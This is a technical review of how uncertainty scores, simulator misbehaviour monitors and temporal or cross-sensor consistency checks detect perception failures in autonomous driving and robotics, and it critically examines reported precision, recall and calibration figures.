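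In a later version of the study, which appeared at a computer-vision workshop in June 2026, Durasov and colleagues look at whole scenes. The detector missed at least one object in nearly 24% of them, and the method caught 14.9% of the "high-risk" cases for the lidar FocalFormer and 11.2% for DeformFormer. "High-risk" seems to mean only that the detector missed something. The researchers explain that a planner could steer into an object it has no record of, but they set no criterion for speed, distance or predicted collision. A parked car missed far down a side street would apparently count as much as a pedestrian ahead.

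If the 24% applies to the lidar FocalFormer, about 3.6% of all scenes contain a miss that the method catches, and about 20% contain one that it does not. The recall also comes without a false alarm rate. Flagging 15% of all scenes at random would catch 15% of the high-risk ones, so these two figures alone do not show that the score is better than chance. The search for locations is better evidence for the method, which had about twice the precision of entropy there.

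### Relabelling with a fixed budget

A weak score can still be useful if it directs people to places somewhat more worth checking than random ones. Durasov and colleagues tested this on automatic labelling, in which a detector trained on some labelled scenes labels the rest, and a new detector then trains on everything. They had people check or add 30,000 boxes, allotting a third to the most uncertain scenes, a third to the most uncertain boxes and a third to places where the detector might have missed an object. The comparison detectors started with 1,000 more labelled scenes, so the total human work was equal.

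With the work needed to label 10,000 scenes, guided checking slightly raised the lidar FocalFormer's mean average precision (mAP, the AP averaged over classes), from 59.4% to 59.6% in three runs with different random seeds. The difference was larger than the variation between runs. With 20,000 scenes, DeformFormer reached 64.3% on human labels alone. Adding automatic labels lowered this to 61.0%, and guided checking raised it only to 61.5%.

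The savings look larger when measured in labelled scenes. The table gives the number needed to reach a fixed accuracy.

| FocalFormer version and target | Human labels only | With automatic labels | With guided checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar, 62% | 17,600 | 16,800 | 15,400 |
| Lidar and cameras, 68% | 14,500 | 11,600 | 10,100 |

The reported savings are 12.5% and 30% compared with human labels alone. Part of these savings comes from the automatic labels, which need no uncertainty score. Compared with automatic labelling, guided checking saved 8% and 13%. Because the budget covered three kinds of check, the totals do not show whether the search for missed objects contributed to the savings.

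### Unknown objects with known labels

Research on unknown objects began with the opposite failure, in which the detector draws a box and gives it the wrong class. Dhamija, Gunther and colleagues (2020), in *The Overlooked Elephant of Object Detection*, proposed the first test protocol for open-set detection, where the test images contain classes missing from the training labels. They found that detectors often reported unknown objects as known ones with very high confidence, although training was supposed to make them reject everything outside their classes. *Expanding Low Density Latent Regions for Open Set Object Detection* (2022) describes a standard detector that confidently labelled a zebra as a horse because its training set had horses but no zebras. An uncertainty score based on confidence would be low for that box.

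Many later methods, such as VOS (2022), add a score that sorts the boxes into known and unknown. VOS generates artificial features in regions where the known classes are rare and trains the detector to treat them as unknown. This changes how the detector classifies a box but not whether it proposes one. SynOE-OD, by Ilyas and colleagues, instead uses an image generator to add unusual objects to street images and trains the detector to put boxes around them, with "unknown" as an additional class. The researchers trained both on the same street images and compared them with the detector trained only on ordinary classes.

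| Detector | RoadObstacle: found, of 557 | False boxes | Lost and Found: found, of 1,928 | False boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classes only | 142 | 144 | 553 | 3,932 |
| VOS | 16 | 17 | 334 | 921 |
| SynOE-OD | 474 | 471 | 1,245 | 2,565 |

Training on painted objects raised recall on RoadObstacle from 25.5% to 85.2%, so training can prevent many missed detections. About half of SynOE-OD's boxes on RoadObstacle were false, and about two-thirds on Lost and Found. A reviewer could work with these ratios, but the share of false boxes would be much higher on ordinary roads, where obstacles are rare. The ordinary detector's false boxes are not directly comparable, because the test treated everything that detector found as "unknown", which may include correctly recognised cars.

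The results differ on RoadAnomaly, which consists of web photographs with strange objects. The ordinary detector put boxes around 445 of the 731 objects, slightly more than SynOE-OD's 419, but its boxes necessarily had the wrong class, as with the zebra. The detector mostly missed small obstacles on the road, but more often gave the objects in the web photographs a known label. To catch both kinds of object, a fleet needs a score on the boxes and some way of finding objects that have no box.

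Adding the "unknown" class lowered the detector's mAP on ordinary objects from 40.8% to 38.8%. AP fell from 35.8% to 32.3% for bicycles and by less than a point for pedestrians. Using a quarter of the painted objects kept most of the benefit and reduced the drop in mAP on ordinary objects to 0.4 points. AP on RoadObstacle was then 46.4%, compared with 48.7% for the full set and 12.0% for none.

Detectors that accept a text description can also detect objects outside a fixed list of classes. With several prompts, one such detector reached an AP of 48.5% on RoadObstacle without training for the task, close to the weakest of three versions of SynOE-OD. The best version reached 57.6%. But these detectors need a prompt that describes the object in some way, and nobody can name an unknown hazard in advance.

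The newest methods still make confident mistakes. *Beyond Proposals* (2026) groups overlapping boxes that seem to belong to one object and applies a single decision, known or unknown, to the group. If the evidence wrongly favours a known class, this step deletes the "unknown" boxes and keeps the wrong label. If the evidence is weak, it can delete so many boxes that the object is missed. In crowded scenes, it can also group boxes from different objects and give them all the same wrong label. The step may give the planner cleaner output, but it removes the conflict between boxes, which is the useful signal for a data filter. A fleet should therefore compute the filter's score before such a step.

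### Calibration when conditions change

The confidence values of boxes may no longer be reliable when the weather or the city changes. Oksuz, Joy and Dokania (2023) argued in *Towards Building Self Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification* that a detector should provide a reliable uncertainty for the whole scene, and that calibration measures should consider a box's position as well as its class. In *Query2Uncertainty*, Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) tested calibration under changed conditions with a camera detector and a lidar detector on nuScenes.

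Their basic measure sorts the boxes into 25 bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with the share of its boxes that are correct:

D-ECE = Σ_b w_b |s̄_b − π_b|

Here s̄_b is the average confidence in bin b, π_b is the share of its boxes that are correct, and w_b is the bin's share of all boxes. Missed objects do not affect this error, because it is an average over boxes. The researchers calculated the error for each class and averaged the results, so that cars would not dominate. To change the conditions, they used versions of the same recordings with ten kinds of artificial corruption at three levels of severity. The table gives the error in percentage points.

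| Adjustment | Camera, normal | Camera, corrupted | Lidar, normal | Lidar, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 | 13.0 | 15.5 | 22.5 |
| One temperature for all classes | 7.9 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 15.8 |
| Isotonic regression for each class | 3.0 | 7.4 | 1.9 | 7.1 |
| The same, with feature density | 3.0 | 7.2 | 1.8 | 6.9 |

Isotonic regression adjusts each confidence value using a rising curve fitted to labelled examples. It worked very well in normal conditions, but its error more than doubled for the camera and nearly quadrupled for the lidar when the data were corrupted. The method proposed by Beemelmanns and colleagues also accounts for how familiar an object is. These detectors produce each box from a list of 256 numbers called a query. A normalising flow learns the density of the queries that led to correct boxes in training, and the method adjusts each new box's confidence according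 to the density of its query.

This helped in every test on corrupted data in the table, but only by about 0.2 points. The benefit was larger when the camera detector was trained and calibrated in Boston and tested in Singapore, where the error fell from 5.1 to 3.6 points. It was also larger for a measure that gives a correct box less credit the further its centre is from the true centre. On the corrupted lidar data, the error for that measure fell from 11.1 to 9.3 points.

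Ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout did worse than a single unadjusted detector. The ensemble of six had an error of 9.1 points for the camera and 16.0 for the lidar in normal conditions, and it lowered the camera detector's mAP from 38.3% to 33.2%. Its estimates of box position were also far too confident. Beemelmanns and colleagues attribute the poor results to the step that merges the members' boxes, because nuScenes contains rows of traffic cones and barriers that the software easily combines into one object. The software also removed every cluster with only one box. If only one of the six members detects a cyclist, the merged output therefore omits the cyclist despite this strong disagreement. The results are evidence against this way of merging boxes more than against disagreement as a signal.

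### Errors inside a good average

A detector with zero calibration error could still make many confident mistakes. Suppose a bin contains 100 boxes, each with a confidence of 0.8. Fifty are from dry roads, and all of these are correct. The other 50 are from wet roads, and only 30 of these are correct. In total 80 of the 100 boxes are correct, which matches the confidence, so the bin adds nothing to the calibration error. But on wet roads the confidence is 20 points too high, and the 20 wrong boxes have the same score as the 80 correct ones.

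Beemelmanns and colleagues also calculated a measure that does not let boxes offset each other. It takes the difference between confidence and quality for each box separately and then averages the differences:

LaACE = (1/n) Σ_j |s_j − q_j|

The quality q_j is 1 for a perfectly placed box and falls to 0 when the centre is 2 metres off or the box matches no object. For the lidar detector with the density adjustment, this error was 17.6 points, compared with 8.9 when the researchers averaged within bins first. Some of the difference is unavoidable, because a confidence between 0 and 1 cannot match both the correct and the wrong boxes that receive it. In the example above, if the correct boxes are perfectly placed, their quality differs from their confidence by 0.2 and that of the wrong boxes by 0.8, so the average error is 0.32 even with perfect calibration.

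Calibration may not change which boxes an operator selects, because adjusting confidence with a rising curve keeps the boxes of a class in the same order, apart from ties. If the operator sends the 1,000 pedestrian boxes with the lowest confidence to be labelled, they will be nearly the same boxes with or without calibration. Calibration helps when the operator needs a probability, for example to estimate how many of those boxes are wrong. The density adjustment can change the order, because it can give two boxes with the same confidence different scores if one has unfamiliar features.

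## Tests in driving simulators: warnings before a failure

In a simulator, researchers can let a network drive until the car leaves the road, log a score for every frame, and check whether the score crossed its threshold in the seconds before. Labelled images can show that a network made a mistake, but not what the vehicle would have done next. The simulator test looks for failures of the whole vehicle, which are closer to hazardous errors than mislabelled pixels or misplaced boxes.

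An early study, *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* (Michelmore, Kwiatkowska and Gal, 2018), used uncertainty to predict crashes up to five seconds ahead and found mutual information promising. Several later studies share one setup, in which a car drives around a closed track in a simulator from the online school Udacity. A network such as NVIDIA's DAVE-2, trained on images of human driving in sunshine, receives the front camera's image and outputs a steering angle. The network does not detect objects, so these tests show whether a score predicts bad steering but provide little evidence about missed pedestrians.

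### SelfOracle and the Gamma threshold

In *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Stocco and Calzana (2019) tested SelfOracle, the autoencoder monitor that Grewal and colleagues later used for comparison, with three steering networks on three tracks. They ran 72 two-lap simulations at up to 30 mph, in sunshine, rain, snow, fog, a day-night cycle, and combinations of these. The bad weather grew and faded over a minute. Whenever the car left the road or hit something, the simulator put it back on the track.

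The score is the autoencoder's reconstruction error, averaged over the last few frames so that a single odd image does not cause an alarm. To set a threshold, the researchers need only normal driving, which is an advantage when the failures of interest are unknown. If the error at each pixel follows a bell curve, the average squared error s approximately follows a Gamma distribution, which has only positive values and a long right tail:

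f(s) = β^α s^(α−1) exp(−βs) / Γ(α)

Here α sets the shape of the curve, β sets its scale, and Γ(α) is a constant that makes the total probability 1. The researchers choose the α and β that best fit the errors from sunny driving, pick an acceptable false alarm rate, and set the threshold so that this share of the area under the curve lies above it. In their example α is 15 and β is 392, so the average error is 15/392, or 0.038. A false alarm rate of 5% gives a threshold of 0.056, and a rate of 1% gives 0.065.

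They divided the recordings into windows of about three seconds. An alarm counted as a correct warning only if it came in a window that ended more than four seconds before the failure. They also counted false alarms during safe driving in bad weather, which some later studies did not. The table gives the results for the best-known version of the autoencoder, over all three networks.

| Chosen false alarm rate | Actual rate, sunny laps | Actual rate, unfamiliar conditions | Recall | Precision |
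|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.6% | 11.9% | 77% | 28% |
| 1% | 0.2% | 5.2% | 56% | 32% |

The threshold set with the Gamma curve worked fairly well in sunshine but not in other weather. At the 5% setting, false alarms were more than twice as frequent as intended, and SelfOracle gave 1,027 false alarms and 405 correct warnings. At the 1% setting, the false alarm rate in unfamiliar conditions was more than twenty times the rate on sunny laps, an increase that Stocco and Calzana call moderate.

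The warnings hardly got worse when the researchers required them earlier, up to about six seconds before the failure. They attribute this to the test tracks, which always contained a fairly high level of unusual features. An alarm six seconds before a crash in heavy rain may therefore have been a response to the rain, which also fell during many stretches that the car drove safely.

The results for the individual networks are consistent with this. Chauffeur failed least, with 121 windows in which a warning was needed, compared with 196 and 209 for the other two. At the 5% setting, SelfOracle's precision was 20% with Chauffeur and about 33% with the others. Because the autoencoder's score does not depend on the steering network, a network that fails less often gets about as many alarms, and more of them are false.

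### Attention maps and damaged networks

An autoencoder has little to react to if the weather is normal and the steering network is at fault. Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022), in *ThirdEye*, therefore computed a score from the steering network itself. An attention map shows how strongly each pixel influences the output:

h(x) = ∂f(x)/∂x

where f(x) is the steering angle for image x. The raw map is noisy, so ThirdEye adds random noise to 20 copies of the image and averages their maps. In normal driving, the influential pixels lie mainly along the edges of the lane. Before a failure, more of them may lie in the background. ThirdEye turns the maps into a score in one of three ways: the average intensity, the change in intensity from one frame to the next, or the error of an autoencoder trained on normal maps.

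The test included 51 laps in bad weather, plus 20 laps in sunshine driven by deliberately damaged versions of DAVE-2. A software tool introduced real developer mistakes into these versions, such as wrong labels in the training data or a badly chosen learning rate. The researchers discarded networks that failed constantly and kept those that could drive but sometimes left the road. The damaged networks accounted for 66% of the 349 failures.

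With the score based on changes between maps, ThirdEye had a recall of 99% and a precision of 44%, compared with 86% and 31% for SelfOracle. The difference was largest for the damaged networks, where ThirdEye detected all failures three seconds in advance and SelfOracle detected 54%. In one case, a damaged network missed a right-hand bend and drove straight off the road. ThirdEye's score rose a few seconds before the car left the road, while the error of SelfOracle's autoencoder crossed its threshold only once the car was off the track and the camera no longer showed road.

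### Ensembles and dropout on 265 failures

Grewal and colleagues reused these runs, counted 265 failures in them, and added ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout. They split the bad weather into an extreme benchmark, with darkness or dark skies, and a moderate one, with rain, fog or snow in normal light. They scored one-second windows and again set thresholds with a Gamma curve. The table gives percentages averaged over the three benchmarks. Those in the first two columns are also averaged over the three seconds before a failure.

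| Method | Precision | Recall | Recall, 1 second before | Recall, 3 seconds before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 50 | 96 | 94 | 100 | 84 |
| Ensemble of 10 | 79 | 96 | 100 | 88 |
| Ensemble of 5 | 78 | 94 | 100 | 84 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 32 samples | 37 | 92 | 98 | 83 |
| SelfOracle | 60 | 79 | 94 | 64 |
| ThirdEye | 24 | 88 | 93 | 82 |

At 30 mph, a car covers 40 metres in three seconds. Across the benchmarks, how much recall drops at that distance depends heavily on the cause of the failure.

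| Recall, 3 seconds before (%) | Extreme weather | Moderate weather | Damaged networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 50 | 100 | 70 | 81 |
| Ensemble of 10 | 100 | 79 | 87 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 32 samples | 96 | 63 | 88 |
| SelfOracle | 89 | 62 | 41 |
| ThirdEye | 93 | 62 | 91 |

All the methods did well in extreme weather, where the images look very different from the training data throughout. In moderate weather, every method missed at least a fifth of the failures at three seconds. Failures in moderate weather are more worrying for a fleet, because the car leaves the road even though the scene looks nearly normal.

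Grewal and colleagues trained new networks for the ensembles and kept only those that could drive several sunny laps without a mistake. They describe no damaged ensembles. In the tests of damaged networks, healthy networks therefore seem to have scored images recorded while a damaged one was steering. The healthy networks probably disagreed because the car had drifted into positions that were rare in their training data. That disagreement would be a useful signal, but it would not show that a faulty network's own uncertainty reveals its fault.

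The ranking of the two older monitors also changed. In the ThirdEye study, ThirdEye scored 85% and SelfOracle 57% on a measure that combines precision and recall but gives recall more weight. Grewal and colleagues got 66% for ThirdEye and 75% for SelfOracle. They attribute the change to calculating the window length from each run's actual frame rate instead of always using 15 frames. They also ran SelfOracle with a target false alarm rate of 1%, instead of the earlier study's 5%. If such choices can reverse the order of two methods, differences of a few points between the others are weak evidence that one is better.

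### False alarms on sunny laps

The precision figures depend on which laps are checked for false alarms. Grewal and colleagues counted false alarms only on sunny laps driven by an undamaged network, one lap for each benchmark, and the ThirdEye study did the same. An alarm that stayed on while a car drove safely through unfamiliar snow would therefore not lower a method's precision. However, both papers also describe precision as measured in anomalous conditions, which is hard to reconcile with this definition.

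Under this rule, a sensor that only detected rain, snow, fog or darkness would score almost perfectly on both weather benchmarks, because it would be on before nearly every failure and off on every sunny lap. It couldn't tell a dangerous snowy road from a harmless one, and the benchmarks can't show whether an ensemble does any better. The sensor's flaw would show only in the tests with damaged networks, which drove in sunshine.

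The small amount of sunny driving also affects the comparison between ensembles. The ten-member ensemble had a lower average precision than the 50-member one only because of the extreme-weather benchmark, where its precision was 42% and the larger ensemble's was 100%. Both ensembles detected every failure there, so the difference must come from false alarms, apparently in a single sunny lap. On the other two benchmarks, the ten-member ensemble was slightly more precise.

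Two other choices favour all the methods. The researchers seem to have used the same sunny laps to fit the thresholds and to count the false alarms. They also tried five confidence levels for each method and reported the one that worked best on the test runs. That level set a target false alarm rate of 0.1% for the ensembles, 1% for SelfOracle and dropout, and 5% for ThirdEye. A fleet operator would have to pick the level before knowing which failures will occur.

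SelfOracle's results suggest how much the counting rule could matter. At the same 1% setting, its precision was 60% in this test and 32% in its original test, which included safe driving in bad weather. The tests differ in other ways, including their windows and mix of failures, so the rule probably explains only part of the gap. A similar correction for the ensembles would require rerunning them on safe laps in rain and snow.

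### Other simulators and a monitor that can brake

Failures in a simulator can be specific to that simulator. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes a version of DAVE-2 that sometimes moved into the left lane in the BeamNG simulator when a road segment shorter than 15 metres led into a left turn. In the other simulators, the car stayed in its lane. A score that predicts lane departures in one simulator may therefore predict failures that would not happen in another simulator or on a real road. Grewal and colleagues list tests on physical vehicles and on driving systems with separate perception software as future work.

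Naziri and Stocco (2025), in *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, also tested SelfOracle in CARLA, a simulator with city streets and traffic. They used it to look for near misses in runs without a collision, which is close to what a fleet operator wants from a data filter. Their own tool, Foresee, predicts the paths of the car and nearby road users and picks the moments when those paths come close or cross. It then reruns a short clip around each moment with small changes, such as a different vehicle model, and records any collisions.

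Foresee exposed 129% more failures than a random choice of moments and 38% more than SelfOracle. SelfOracle therefore exposed about 66% more than random choice, so reconstruction error carries some information about near misses in traffic. Predicted paths carry more, but Foresee gets exact positions from the simulator. A vehicle on the road has only the positions that its perception software reports, which don't include pedestrians the software misses.

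In most of these tests, the alarm has no effect on the car, but in Guerin and colleagues' test, any alarm makes the car brake and stay stopped for the rest of the run. In their CARLA scenario, a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars, and a monitor checks the image for low contrast and the detector's boxes for sudden changes. They ran the scenario 53 times with faults in the image, such as smoke, sun flare and noise.

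The monitor performed better on individual frames than in the driving loop. It caught 76% of the frames with a detection error, and false alarms made up only 6.5% of all frames. In the driving loop, it prevented only half of the accidents and reduced the time the car spent moving by 80%. A run lasted 220 frames, so 6.5% amounts to about 14 false alarms per run, and the first one was enough to end the trip. A data filter with the same false alarms would have stored about 14 unnecessary frames per run.

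### When an alarm comes too late

The most detailed evidence on thresholds and timing comes from robot arms. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) studied networks that control a simulated arm from camera images and a written instruction. It set each monitor to raise false alarms on 5% of successful attempts in one set of data, then measured the false alarm rate on held-out data. A monitor that uses the network's internal features had a rate of 26.5% on tasks it had not seen. A simpler monitor, which measures how long the arm has barely moved, had a rate of about 7% on new attempts at familiar tasks. The monitors differ in other ways, but one would expect more false alarms on new tasks, and SelfOracle behaved similarly in new weather.

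To measure timing, the researchers saved the state of the simulation at regular intervals and restarted it many times from each point. They used these runs to find the last moment at which an attempt still had an estimated success rate of at least 50%. Of 66 failures by one network, only 14 had such a moment if the robot carried on as before. That number rose to 34 if the robot could use a scripted recovery, in which the arm pauses, may release the object, and pulls back before trying again.

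For those 34 failures, the last chance to recover came at a median of step 64 of 220. The movement monitor detected 88% of this network's failures, but its alarm came at step 133 on average. When the robot could only carry on, every monitor was late in more than half of the cases that could be judged. An alarm at a random time would also have been late in about 73% of the recoverable failures, so the alarms were late partly because these attempts became unrecoverable early.

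This did not show up in the usual accuracy measures. Every failed attempt ran to the limit of 220 steps, so a score that only counted steps separated failures from successes with an AUROC of 1. The movement monitor had an AUROC of 0.98 over whole attempts, but only 0.64 when the researchers restricted it to an early part of each attempt. Attempt length thus affected the scores much as the weather did in the Udacity tests.

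Whether an alarm is worth acting on also depends on costs. If a share p of attempts fail, stopping and starting again pays off only when the false alarm rate is below

f* = [p / (1 − p)] × (saving per failure / cost per false alarm)

where the saving is averaged over all failures, including any that the monitor misses. For one network, p was 13.7%. A perfect detector that stopped every doomed attempt immediately would have saved 0.23 of the cost of a reset each time, while a false alarm cost up to 1.3 resets. The acceptable rate is then 2.8%. Across both networks it was between 2.0% and 3.3%, and for the real movement monitor it was 1% or less.

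These limits do not carry over to driving. A crash does far more harm than a wasted attempt, which would raise the acceptable rate, but failures on the road are far rarer than one attempt in seven, which would lower it. The researchers found that monitoring became more useful as failures became more common. When they weakened a network, the monitor that uses internal features reduced costs in three of six tests, with the largest reduction where 34% of attempts failed.

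A late alarm is much less of a problem for a data filter than for a system that must warn before a failure. If the car keeps the last 30 seconds of sensor data in memory, it can still save the whole event when the alarm comes two seconds after a near miss. A threshold that does not transfer is still a problem. If a fleet plans storage for false alarms on 5% of its harmless scenes but gets them on 26.5%, it needs about five times as much space for them.

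## Flicker over time and disagreement between sensors

Some of a detector's mistakes show up as inconsistencies between frames or between sensors. A pedestrian in plain view cannot vanish for a tenth of a second, and a car that the lidar places 20 metres ahead should also be in the camera image. Checking for these inconsistencies requires no labels or confidence values, so it can catch some of the confident errors that uncertainty scores miss. But it works only if the detector gets the object right in at least one frame or with at least one sensor.

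### Gaps, class changes and jumps

Checks over time rely on a tracker to link boxes across frames. In the invented example below, a camera takes ten frames a second while a pedestrian walks past.

| Frame | Detector's output | Confidence | Horizontal position (pixels) | Height (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pedestrian | 0.82 | 600 | 84 |
| 2 | Pedestrian | 0.78 | 606 | 85 |
| 3 | No box | – | – | – |
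| 4 | Pedestrian | 0.80 | 618 | 87 |
| 5 | Pedestrian | 0.84 | 624 | 88 |

After frame 2, the tracker predicts a box at about 612 pixels. It finds none in frame 3 but keeps the track open for a few frames, and the box in frame 4 is where the pedestrian should be. The check therefore flags frame 3. An uncertainty score would give little sign of the miss, because the pedestrian has no box in frame 3 and the boxes before and after have fairly high confidence.

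The same track can reveal other errors. If the detector called the person a cyclist in frame 4 and a pedestrian again in frame 5, at least one label would be wrong. Such class changes also preceded the fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona. A box 130 pixels tall in frame 4 would mean that the pedestrian's height in the image had grown by half in a fifth of a second. If the boxes have positions in metres, a jump of 3 metres from one frame to the next implies a speed of 108 km/h.

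In *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020) turned such expectations into short programs called model assertions. Each takes a model's inputs and outputs and returns a number above zero if there is probably an error. Their "flicker" assertion flags an object that disappears and returns within a chosen time T. "Appear" flags an object that appears only briefly, and "multibox" flags three boxes that overlap heavily. None needed more than 60 lines of code.

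The flicker assertion works only when frames are close together. In the nuScenes recordings that the study used for driving, frames are half a second apart. If an object is missing from one frame, a full second passes between sightings, which is long enough for a pedestrian to walk behind a van and reappear. Kang and colleagues did not use the assertion on these recordings.

Flicker can also be used to score a whole drive. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Temporal Object Detection from Robotic Perspectives*, divide the number of missing boxes by the combined length of all tracks, which gives 1/5 for the pedestrian above. They also count tracks shorter than 3 or 10 frames. To measure jitter, they use a Fourier transform to split each box's movement into slow and fast components. Real objects move smoothly, so strong fast components indicate that the box is shaking rather than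 the object.

### How often detectors flicker

Tung, Goel and colleagues (2022), in *Why Accuracy Is Not Enough*, measured flicker with labels that identify each person across frames. If n objects are present in two successive frames, the detector finds a of them only in the earlier frame and b only in the later one, then its consistency is

C = (n − a − b) / n

In one example, a detector finds three of four people in each of two frames taken 0.03 seconds apart, but misses a woman in one frame and a man in the other. Its accuracy is the same in both frames, but its consistency is (4 − 1 − 1)/4, or 50%, because two of the four people are detected in only one frame. Across four common detectors and eleven videos, average consistency ranged from 83.2% to 97.1%.

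Even at 97.1%, ten people in view at 30 frames a second would produce about nine changes between "detected" and "missed" every second. A fleet that kept every scene with a gap in detection would keep nearly every scene from a busy street, so it needs a way to rank the gaps.

Some of this flicker also depends on confidence. Tung and colleagues discarded boxes with a confidence below 0.7, so a pedestrian whose detection confidence varies between 0.68 and 0.72 appears and disappears in the output. An uncertainty score could find that pedestrian too, if the software kept the boxes below the threshold.

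Flicker can itself be hazardous. In tests for *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), the vehicle alternated between braking and accelerating in 52.4% of the runs in which detections came and went between frames. The share was 61.2% when another car cut in.

### Comparing lidar with camera, and left with right

To compare lidar with a camera, the software converts the corners of each lidar box into the camera's coordinates and projects them onto the image. A point X metres to the right of the camera, Y metres below it and Z metres ahead lands at

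u = f·X/Z + u₀ and v = f·Y/Z + v₀

where f is the focal length in pixels and (u₀, v₀) is the image centre. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a pedestrian 0.6 metres wide and 1.7 metres tall at a distance of 20 metres covers 30 by 85 pixels. If no camera box overlaps this rectangle, either the lidar detector invented a pedestrian or the camera detector missed one. Kang and colleagues wrote an assertion of this type after contacts at an autonomous-vehicle company told them that its lidar and camera models sometimes disagreed. The mismatch doesn't show which sensor is wrong, but a person reviewing the scene can usually tell.

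A stereo pair consists of two cameras a distance B apart. An object appears further to the right in the left image than in the right one, by a number of pixels called the disparity:

d = f·B/Z

With cameras half a metre apart, the pedestrian at 20 metres has a disparity of 25 pixels. The software shifts the box from the right image by 25 pixels and looks for a matching box in the left image. The two detections are less independent than those from lidar and camera, because the images look alike and pass through the same detector. Comparing them can reveal a mistake that depends on small details of the image, but is unlikely to reveal one caused by a class missing from the training data.

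Ramanagopal, Anderson and colleagues (2017), in *Failing to Learn*, tested both stereo and temporal checks for finding missed cars in a fleet's unlabelled recordings. They counted a possible miss whenever a tracked car had no box in the current frame, or a box shifted from one camera's image to the other's had no match there. Many of these mismatches come from a drifting tracker or a poor disparity estimate, so they trained a small classifier to separate real misses from the rest, using properties such as the suspected car's position, size and overlap with other boxes. They trained it on 12 video-game sequences and tested it on 92 others and on KITTI, a set of real recordings from a car.

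The table gives average precision on KITTI for three detectors.

| Check | Detector | All mismatches flagged | With the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over time | SSD | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| | Faster R-CNN | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| | RRC | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Stereo | SSD | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| | Faster R-CNN | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| | RRC | 0.81 | 0.88 |

The score of 0.94 is impressive, but it measures only how well the classifier sorts mismatches. A car that the detector misses in every frame and in both images produces no mismatch and doesn't lower the score, so 0.94 is not the share of missed cars that the check finds.

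Another of their results allows a rough estimate of the share of missed cars that the checks found. They added the suspected cars to the detectors' output, which raised F1 from 84.0% to 87.5% for RRC and from 80.2% to 81.0% for Faster R-CNN. If all the boxes were correct before and after, the two checks together recovered about a fifth of RRC's missed cars but only 4% of Faster R-CNN's. If some of the added boxes were false, the real shares were higher.

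The two checks found mostly different errors. With RRC on KITTI, the temporal check flagged 1,335 misses and the stereo check 1,509, but only 493 appeared in both sets. Ramanagopal and colleagues also plotted suspected misses on a map of Oxford, where several junctions had about twice the error rate of similar ones nearby. A developer could use such a map to decide where to record more data, even if many individual flags are wrong.

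### How many flags contain an error

For each of their assertions, Kang and colleagues checked 50 randomly chosen flags. The detector had made an error in 96% of the flicker flags, 88% of the appear flags, 100% of the multibox flags and 98% of the flags for disagreement between lidar and camera. In the remaining flicker and appear cases, the detector was right but the software had linked the boxes wrongly.

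These figures are much higher than the precision of most scores in earlier sections, but the detectors were weak. The camera detector in the driving test had an mAP of 10.6%, so nearly any disagreement with the lidar would have involved a real mistake. A better detector would make fewer mistakes, but mismatches caused by calibration or by an object hidden from one sensor would stay just as common, so a smaller share of flags would be real errors. The study also doesn't report recall, so the number of missed errors is unknown.

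Its evidence on confident errors is more useful for a fleet. The researchers took the ten most confident errors that each video assertion found and compared their confidence with that of all boxes. For gaps, which have no box, they used the average confidence of the surrounding boxes. Some errors were at the 94th percentile, so only about 6% of boxes had higher confidence. A search for low confidence would have missed all of these errors.

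A hand-written rule finds only the kind of error that its developer thought of. Kang, Arechiga and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions*, instead learn what normal tracks look like from existing labels. Their system, Fixy, estimates how common each box volume and speed is for each class, and scores a track by the average logarithm of these values:

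s = (1/n) Σᵢ ln qᵢ

For example, a truck might have volumes of 44.8 and 45.9 cubic metres in two frames and a speed of 2 m/s, with values of 0.37, 0.39 and 0.21 for these measurements and a score of −1.17. A "truck" whose volume doubles between frames would score much lower, even if its boxes overlap and none is missing.

To test whether this adds anything, the researchers removed all errors that the flicker, appear and multibox rules had already found. They then checked the ten most suspicious remaining tracks in each of five scenes. Of these, 82% contained errors, compared with 42% of those chosen by uncertainty. Some errors had a confidence of 95%, and many persisted through every frame. The test covered at most 50 tracks per method, but the difference is large.

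Fixy can also find objects that people forgot to label. The researchers found unlabelled objects in 32 of 46 scenes from a public dataset by the ride-hailing company Lyft. In a 15-second scene from their own data, they counted 24 such objects, 18 of which were among Fixy's ten highest-ranked suspects for each class. Fixy also found a motorcycle that an internal audit had missed, which was close to the vehicle and in view for less than a second. Some of a monitor's apparent false alarms on labelled data may therefore be real objects.

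### Choosing between a miss and a false box

A gap in a track may mean that the detector missed a real object or that the boxes around the gap are false. *Temporal Coherence for Active Learning in Videos* (Zolfaghari Bengar, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues, 2019) tracks every box forwards and backwards in time and chooses the explanation with the lowest total penalty. The penalty is 1 for each box declared false, 1 for each gap declared a miss, and 1 for each link between a box and a gap that contradict each other, such as a real box next to an empty gap.

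In the five-frame example, the gap is linked to four boxes. Treating the gap as empty while accepting the boxes carries a penalty of 4, as does labeling all four boxes false. Labeling the gap as a single miss carries a penalty of 1, the lowest of the three, so the method correctly labels it a miss.

Now suppose the detector finds the pedestrian only in frame 3. Tracking this box in both directions creates gaps in the other four frames. Treating the gaps as misses carries a penalty of 4, while treating the box as false carries a penalty of 1, so the method treats the box as false. It flags frame 3 for the wrong reason and doesn't flag the four frames in which the detector missed the pedestrian.

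The researchers used the estimated number of false boxes to choose frames for labelling. On synthetic road scenes with 12% of the frames labelled, this gave an mAP of 59.9%, compared with 59.7% for entropy and 57.8% for random selection. Choosing the frames that truly had the most false boxes gave 60.7%, so even perfect knowledge of these errors improved on entropy by only one point. On real videos of cars, bikes and motorcycles with 10% of the frames labelled, the method reached 83.0%, compared with 82.1% for both entropy and random selection.

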